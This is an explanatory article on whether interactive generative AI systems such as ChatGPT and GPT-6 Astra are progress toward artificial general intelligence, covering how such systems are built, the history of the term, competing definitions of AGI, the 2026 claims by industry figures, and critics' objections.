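# Whether interactive generative AI systems are progress toward artificial general intelligence

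## The systems and the claims made about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, human-like competence rather than skill at a single task such as chess. It has several competing definitions. Interactive generative systems produce text, code, images or actions in a back-and-forth exchange with a person or with an environment such as a web browser. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Since 2023, some researchers and executives have described such systems as a step toward AGI, and a few have said the systems already are AGI.

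### How the systems are built

Each system is built around a model, which is a neural network. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides building a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of data, much of it from the internet, and then pre-train the model on it.

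During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that did come next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.1 when *p* was 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly in a way that would have lowered the penalty, and the process repeats over an enormous number of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind most of the recent argument (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

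The result, a base model, continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, because it might follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, sometimes on worked examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens tendencies that earn a reward. The reward may be based on people's preferences among answers (human feedback) or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

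Rewards based on human preferences can favor a fluent answer that is wrong. Automatic checks avoid that problem but exist only where someone can write one, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for a eulogy or a negotiation. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Bengio and colleagues report significant gains from this in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where a checker can verify each step. Strong results in mathematics and programming are thus partly due to more reliable rewards in those fields, and they may be a poor guide to ability elsewhere.

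After training, a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed until the developer trains it again. When the model is running, any other information it uses must be in its context window, the text and other data it can process at one time.

### The model and the system around it

A model turns an input into an output. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the inputs, keeps notes and carries out actions. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. One model can also be part of several systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company offers Astra through ChatGPT Work, its programming agent Codex and an interface for outside developers.

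Conversation depends largely on the harness. The model retains nothing from one message to the next, so the software sends it the earlier exchange along with each new message. This gives the person and the system a chance to repair a misunderstanding, which a program that gives only one answer doesn't offer. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes a comparison that OpenAI published. The task was to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds and asked which industry the person was moving to. OpenAI picked the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra asks the right question, but it does show that a system can ask for missing information before finishing the work. Such exchanges also make the system harder to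 measure, because the person's answers contribute to the final result.

A model acts as an agent by working in a loop. It writes a command, such as a search or a mouse click. The harness executes the command and adds the result, perhaps a web page or an error message, to the context window, and the model writes the next command. Errors matter far more in this loop than in a single reply. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a 100-step task would come out right about 37% of the time. To finish long tasks, an agent must therefore be nearly flawless at each step or be able to notice and undo its mistakes, an ability that a program answering only once never needs.

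AI systems can now take a wider range of actions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described the previous two years as a "connector era", in which a developer had to build a special link before an AI system could use a given piece of software. Astra can instead work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes it moving between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) presents the release as a move from generating responses to carrying out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's demonstrations included laying out a circuit board, formatting a legal contract and drafting a tax return. Fried cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do such work in the real world without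 critical errors.

When a task is too long for the context window, the harness usually lets the model save notes to a file and read them back later. KNTS reports in *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context* that Codex now also keeps earlier context searchable, where before it relied on a compressed version. Brockman told Stratechery that two years earlier his company would have expected very long context windows to be essential, and that a scratchpad with shorter ones had gone "unreasonably far". His interviewer wondered whether AGI would instead need a model that learns continuously. Brockman said that whether learning is stored in notes or weights is a detail, so long as the whole system learns and adapts. Notes preserve facts and instructions well, but it is less clear that they can replace practice. Huxiu objects that the shorthand Astra invents during one puzzle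 is gone by the next.

The verdict on a claim can depend on whether it concerns the model or the system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% through one harness and 99.9% through another that preserved its reasoning between requests. The harness can also affect speed. OpenAI attributes a 1.9-fold increase in task completion speed to Astra's efficiency combined with an update to the Codex harness. But adding to a model does not always help. Brockman said that written instructions his staff had painstakingly prepared for earlier models made Astra perform worse.

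A related risk is crediting one system with another's work. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that Astra is AGI than it is evidence about what OpenAI can build.

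### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military automation and the dangers of new technology. According to Huxiu, almost nobody noticed. Around 2001, a group of researchers planning a book wanted a title that would distinguish their aim from that of the rest of the field. They considered "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" on their mailing list, and the name stuck. Ben Goertzel, who edited the book with Cassio Pennachin, became one of the term's main promoters. In about 2005, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used it first.

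The term "artificial general intelligence" was a reaction against narrow AI such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term was an attempt to get back to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people who talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s were taken for cranks.

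Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research when the label "AGI" came into use, regards it as a pejorative because it implied that everyone else was working on something trivial. She adds that many "narrow" projects, including game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. If work on chess or Go contributed to today's systems, then research can contribute to AGI without looking general at the time.

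The early advocates also distinguished generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were clumsy, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks they were already general. Musser quotes his complaint that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

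In March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper was the first prominent attempt to use a working chatbot as evidence of progress toward AGI, and it reported their observations of an early version of the model. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and assumed it might include any public test, so they made up tasks in conversation and followed up on the answers.

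"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI. It based this on many exchanges with the model across mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other subjects. In one, researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. They then deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which would be hard without some grasp of which lines drew which part. They also asked it to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that nothing fell, and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

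Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They also acknowledged that GPT-4 made arithmetic errors, invented facts, did badly when a text had to be planned in advance, and could not learn from experience after training.

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outsiders could not check the work. The version studied differed from the one released to the public, and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data or the model's design. The study also had no fixed set of tasks or scoring rule, so readers could not tell how many failures there were for each striking success. There was still a fair argument for improvising, since a system is unlikely to have memorised a puzzle invented a minute ago. But such conversations can show only that a system can do something, and almost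 any definition of AGI also requires it to do so reliably.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. OpenAI itself did not declare that Astra was AGI. Horne (2026) made clear in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that "we're there" was Brockman's personal judgement, and Brockman left users to decide for themselves.

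A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The contract was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which for years provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. According to Huxiu, an April 2026 amendment replaced that condition with fixed dates. A declaration would no longer have the large financial consequences it once would have had, and Siegler concludes that "AGI" is now a marketing term.

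Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He has an obvious stake in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Astra's training ran on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had made the same announcement earlier in the year, based on the popularity of AI agents. A commercial interest does not make a statement false, but neither Huang nor Brockman offered a definition or a test, so their claims rest on little besides their authority.

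Opinions differed inside OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). About a week before the launch, he had told *Time* that the company was not quite there, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Huxiu, which collects these remarks, argues that the dispute is a sign that no system has crossed the threshold, because the dispute would have ended if one had. This does not follow, because people who agree on every fact about Astra could still disagree about whether to call it AGI, since they use the term for different things.

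Outside researchers raised different objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected testers to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned whether anyone could assess the claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", and Johnson replied that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She does not think Astra is AGI, because in her view there is no stable definition or measurement by which to judge it. Taken strictly, that reasoning counts equally against a confident denial that Astra is AGI.

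Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, criticized current systems for how much data they consume. He said a truly intelligent machine would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason better. Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test he had set with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which a system should complete at least eight of ten varied tasks.

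### Three claims under one name

These exchanges mix three claims that require different evidence. One, made by Huang, is that AGI already exists. Supporting it requires a definition of AGI and a measurement showing that some system meets it. If AGI means matching every human cognitive ability, one children's puzzle that Astra cannot solve would refute the claim. The same failure would hardly matter under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns only performance on most paid work.

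The claim that these systems are a step toward AGI is about whether they help lead to it. Brockman made this claim in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, where he said that text models are "going to go to AGI". It could be true even if AGI were decades away, and Walsh's eight-year-old does not count against it. Evidence would count against it if it showed that the missing abilities, such as lasting learning from experience, require a different kind of machine to which the present ones contribute little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, took a careful position of this type. It saw "meaningful progress" toward generalisation in Astra and said that it was not claiming AGI.

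The systems may also be an advance in something else, such as automating office work or giving people a better way to operate computers. Goertzel's remark about speed fits this reading. So does the view of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, in which case nothing can be a step toward it. For those who think it does exist, an advance in office automation may also be a step toward AGI. Whether a system that has learned to fill in forms at superhuman speed has moved closer to AGI depends on whether the ability behind the improvement carries over to tasks nobody trained it for.

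## What "general intelligence" and "a step toward it" mean

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in two ways, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) maps on two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: any task at all, any task humans can do, or only the important ones. A system that fills in forms better than any human does well if AGI means doing useful tasks, but badly if it means learning new ones.

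### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the widest scope. Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter gathered definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

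An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. An environment is computable if a program could describe how it behaves, including any element of chance.

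K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string needs a program about as long as the string. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

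Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the weights determine which systems rank higher, and toy environments with very short descriptions can outweigh all of hospital medicine.

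Nobody can calculate Υ, because no procedure computes K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those may still be running after any given time, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never confirm that it has reached it. Legg and Hutter had suggested replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the complexity computable.

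Anyone who approximates Υ must also pick a programming language for counting bits. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice matters little, because translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University also argues that the choice matters, citing a result that a suitable language can make any software agent optimal.

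Only behaviour counts in this definition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter reply that such a machine would be intelligent if the table brought it success in a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked. They care about understanding and consciousness only where these affect performance.

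### Intelligence as learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that would rule out the lookup table. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. Skill at chess is misleading evidence because people and programs can acquire it differently. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which would have served for many other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers, in which case, Chollet says, its play displays their intelligence.

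He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. This measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from anything it encountered before (generalisation difficulty). Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. A test of skill would rank them equal, but Chollet would rank the first far higher, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge.

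ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, sets a threshold on this scale: "AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that the system must solve novel problems it wasn't explicitly designed for. A system that outperforms people but needs a thousand times more practice fails this standard. One that learns quickly but stops improving at a mediocre level might meet it, so the definition may not suit anyone who expects AGI to do expert work.

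*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, notes that Chollet does not say whether a system that learns well only when prompted would qualify, or whether it must also set its own goals. The paper also warns that the definition may in practice measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The computer scientist Ben Recht was blunter in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." That warning and Recht's complaint are more about the puzzles than about the idea of measuring learning efficiency, which could also be done with card games or bookkeeping. If the ranking of systems changed with the material, that would be a reason to doubt that the puzzles measure a general ability.

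Bennett also puts learning first but sets a higher standard. He considers a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" could plan and carry out useful experiments, work out causes and effects, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. It would need motives and some autonomy. He defines adaptability as how many tasks a system can complete, given limits on data and energy. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more.

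Bennett also objects that Legg and Hutter, like Chollet, treat intelligence as a property of software. He writes success as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the hardware that runs it, and *f*₃ the environment, including the person who judges the result. Changing *f*₂ or *f*₃ can change the outcome, so he thinks claims about *f*₁ alone are pointless. Astra, for example, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. Strictly speaking, Bennett's standard applies to a whole system in its setting, so no model by itself could meet it and be an AGI.

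### Economic value and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Under this definition, only economically valuable work counts, and a system can qualify regardless of how efficiently it learned to do that work. ARC Prize calls a similar definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

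Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, like that the charter does not prescribe how the system must work. But they note that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. They also object that a system must be in use before it can produce economic value. For example, software might be able to do a job that the law reserves for licensed people, and changing the law would not change what the software can do.

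The standard also shifts as machines improve. Once software does a task for almost nothing, the task pays little, and "economically valuable work" comes to mean whatever is left. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that an assessor would have to test the system on an ever-growing set of tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a standard that is easier to check, the "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe in *Pathways to AGI*. A system passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without learning that it is a machine. When AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

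OpenAI and Microsoft needed a still more precise definition of AGI for their contract, because Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. According to leaked documents, they defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but it measures profit rather than intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product such as an advertising system, and a laboratory that gave a true AGI away would earn nothing from it.

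The partnership's terms also required independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that a threshold like this changes both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vagueness. Microsoft benefited as long as nobody could declare AGI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he did not expect anyone to achieve AGI as the contract defined it any time soon, and dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking", according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*.

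On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the deal. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the AGI clause is gone.

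### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One dimension is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. They filled in the grid in September 2023, three years before Astra.

| Level | Performance on most of the tasks in scope | Narrow example | General example |
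|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None specified | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
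| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess engine | None yet |

The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system needs neither a robot body nor consciousness to qualify. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI, but they place the definition in OpenAI's charter nearer the Exceptional level.

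Above level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, which makes them more demanding than they look. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Most adults would qualify as a Competent AGI if the list contained only everyday tasks, but if it includes contract law, tax accounting and radiology, a system must match the median practitioner in most of them, which no individual person can do. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are also inconsistent. A system could therefore fail a few tasks that an eight-year-old can do and still qualify, though nobody has said how many.

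A Google follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts to fill the gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. This approach resembles another group of definitions, in which an AGI is a system that equals a well-educated adult in the ability categories used in human intelligence testing.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0 a person does everything. AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant at 2, a collaborator at 3, an expert at 4 and a fully autonomous agent at 5. A collaborator works with a person as an equal, and the two coordinate goals and tasks as they go. One of their examples is a chess player who trains with a chess program. Morris and colleagues think a narrow system at the Expert level or a Competent AGI is likely to be good enough for such a partnership.

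A chess engine can be a good partner, so being one is weak evidence of generality. Working alone is also weak evidence, because people choose how much freedom to give a system and may restrict a very capable one for safety or because they enjoy doing the work. Specific behavior within a partnership can be stronger evidence. When Astra stopped to ask which industry the job-seeker was moving to, it showed, at least in that instance, one of the metacognitive abilities that the general column requires.

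### A calculator, a chess engine and a chatbot

The definitions agree on many verdicts but rank systems differently. The entries below compare a pocket calculator, the chess engine Stockfish and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Morris and colleagues placed all three on their grid. The other entries show what the definitions imply.

| Definition | Pocket calculator | Stockfish | ChatGPT in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
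| Universal intelligence | Close to nothing | Very low | Probably the highest of the three, but nobody can compute it |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | None, since it never learns | Close to none, since its skill is in place before play begins | Some, from examples within a conversation, but well below human |
| OpenAI's charter | Beats people at one small part of paid work | Beats people at almost no paid work | Helps with some paid work, far short of most |
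| Levels of AGI | Level 0, narrow | Level 5, narrow | Level 1, general ("Emerging AGI") |
| Artificial scientist | No | No | No |

No definition in the table makes any of the three a full AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig offered one that does, arguing in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they had the key property, generality. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that a system that can attempt mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They disagree about whether breadth can make up for errors.

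Whether a calculator or a chess engine ranks higher depends on the definition. In the Levels grid, Stockfish is at the top of the narrow column and the calculator does not count as AI. By the charter's standard, the calculator ranks higher, because far more people once earned a living by doing sums than now earn one by playing chess.

Legg and Hutter's formula would probably rank a crude program above Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. They rate Deep Blue very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A program that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation would lose every game of chess, but it could earn rewards in a great many simple environments, and the formula gives those most of the weight. Some readers will take this ranking as proof that the formula is wrong.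 Legg and Hutter would say that the formula captures what "general" means, and that Kasparov, unlike Deep Blue, would still have been a strong player if someone had changed the rules.

By Bennett's definition, one system is more adaptable than another if it can do everything the other can and more. This does not rank Stockfish, the calculator and the 2023 chatbot, because none of them can do everything another can. Stockfish cannot do sums for a user, the calculator cannot play chess, and the chatbot could not play chess as well as Stockfish. If progress means becoming more adaptable in this sense, ChatGPT was not an advance on a chess engine. Most people would say that it was, which suggests that they are counting or weighing tasks rather than requiring the new system to do everything the old one could.

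ChatGPT's rating also depends on how its training is treated. The Levels grid rates its performance regardless of the fact that it was trained on a large part of the internet to reach that level. Chollet counts that training as experience, which lowers the score. The two approaches could therefore rate ChatGPT's intelligence differently even if there were no dispute about what it can do.

### Objections to the concept

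Some researchers think no choice of definition will help. Goldfeder, Yann LeCun of New York University and their co-authors argue that human intelligence is not general, so "human-level general intelligence" contradicts itself. They say evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and planning, and people don't notice what they lack because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he loses to ordinary software. Goldfeder and colleagues consider him good at chess only in comparison with other humans, who they think are bad at it.

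Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun's group (Goldfeder and colleagues) responds that real brains have little of any of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are answering different questions, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without those limits.

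Goldfeder and colleagues argue against definitions that cover every computable task. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem, and add that a system spreading limited energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. Legg and Hutter had already answered the theorem in 2007. The theorem assumes that all problems count equally, but their formula gives some environments more weight than others, so an agent can neglect those with little weight and still score well. The energy argument is harder to dismiss. It still allows the formula to be used to compare agents, but it suggests that no system anyone could build would score near the top.

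The charge of contradiction has less force than it first appears. "As broad as a human" is a clear standard even if humans are narrow compared with what is possible, just as "as tall as a house" is clear although houses are small beside mountains. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quibbling over a word. They reply that the word matters because it names a whole field's goal and tempts researchers to imitate people. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and could also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's view without human ability as the upper limit, and a chatbot could be a step toward it, or fail to be one, in much the same way.

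Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal and list six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Vague concepts make bad science worse, since a researcher who has not said what would count as failure can find support in almost any result. Researchers present choices about which abilities matter as purely technical when those choices are also political and ethical. Goals come to depend on money and luck, as when economic value becomes the definition of intelligence. "Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The sixth trap is excluding other disciplines and communities from setting goals.

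The trap of bad science applies to the evidence about interactive systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which investigates unfamiliar subjects, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. The Microsoft researchers' conversations with GPT-4 were exploratory, but "sparks of AGI" reads like a confirmed hypothesis. As a remedy, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose pursuing several specific goals instead of one grand one. That would improve the research, but it wouldn't make the claim about AGI false.

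Arseny Moskvichev, a researcher at the chipmaker AMD and the Santa Fe Institute, told Science News that AGI is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to recognise it. But people can still tell which direction to go in when a goal is vague. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). When the industrial revolution began, nobody had a precise concept of energy, yet people were learning to harness much more of it. Ngo hopes that the concept of intelligence will become more precise in the same way.

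Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the vagueness of AGI did little harm while every real system was narrow. A program that read postcodes was far from AGI on anyone's definition. The vagueness matters more now that systems are closer to AGI. In 2023, a chatbot that could discuss law and write code was an advance in breadth under any precise definition. But whether the next improvement should be faster learning, more reliable work or the ability to do more paid tasks depends on the definition.

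### Three senses of "step"

A system can be a step toward AGI by scoring higher on an agreed measure, by containing a part that a later general system would keep, or by helping people build such a system faster. People seldom say which of these they mean by "a step", and the same system can qualify in one sense but not the others.

A higher score is the easiest kind of step to establish, once people agree on the measure. In the Levels grid, ChatGPT was a step because it reached level 1 in the general column, but a stronger version of Stockfish would not be one, however well it played chess. On Chollet's measure, a chatbot that does better only because it was trained on more text is not a step. But a score measures a system's current ability, not whether the method behind it can lead to further progress.

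Whether a later system will keep some part of an earlier one is usually clear only in hindsight. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. Yet it combined two methods that Bennett expects an artificial scientist to need: search, which works through possible moves, and approximation, in which a neural network estimates which moves look promising. If he is right, AlphaGo contributed more to AGI than its place in the narrow column suggests. Conversely, a system might score highest on every agreed measure using a method that later systems abandon.

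In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi argues that no single part will be enough for general intelligence. Bakshi lists 23 constraints on it, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and contends that progress on one does not carry over to the others. For example, a language model might improve at computation without getting any closer to being the kind of agent that can hold obligations. If this is correct, it counts against the claim that language models alone will become AGI, but it does not show that a general system could do without them.

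A tool can help build an AGI without resembling one. DeepMind's Genie models, for example, generate a scene frame by frame from a user's written description, responding as the user moves around. The user can be an AI agent, which can then practise in warehouses, streets and forests that nobody had to program by hand. DeepMind promotes Genie partly for this purpose. Genie can be useful for training even if it can't understand a sentence about tax law, as long as the skills agents learn in its generated worlds carry over to the real one. If boxes vanish whenever an agent looks away, the agent may learn to clear a room by looking away, which wouldn't work in a real room.

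Genie may also contain a lasting part. A "world model" is a model that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such models as promising for planning and for handling new tasks without practice. An agent could use one to try out an action before taking it. This role would differ from generating practice grounds, and evidence that Genie is good at one is not evidence that it is good at the other.

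The tool sense needs a limit because almost anything that helps engineers build AI satisfies it, including pocket calculators and electricity. Calling a tool a step toward general intelligence is informative only when someone also says how much slower the work would go without it and whether it relieves a real bottleneck. Chatbots that write code for AI researchers could qualify under the same test.

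### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for decades a leading critic of AI, thought it was a mistake to call an early success a first step, because doing so assumes that there is a successful last one. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake in the 1960s, and compares people who make it to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by carrying on. In another version, which Dreyfus had also used, the first monkey to climb a tree claims to be making progress toward a flight to the moon.

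The monkey is higher than before, so it has made progress if the agreed measure is height. The fallacy is to predict that more climbing will bring the moon within reach. A rising score on a set of puzzles may likewise be a real improvement but give no basis for predicting further progress, because the method may reach its limit.

Dreyfus's argument weakens claims about lasting parts more, because nothing in the monkey's technique ends up in a rocket. Anyone who says that a future AGI will contain something like today's language models must therefore give a reason beyond the models' success so far. The argument barely weakens the claim that these models are a step in the tool sense, since a crane that never leaves the ground can help to assemble a rocket. But the crane helps only if somebody knows how to build the rocket.

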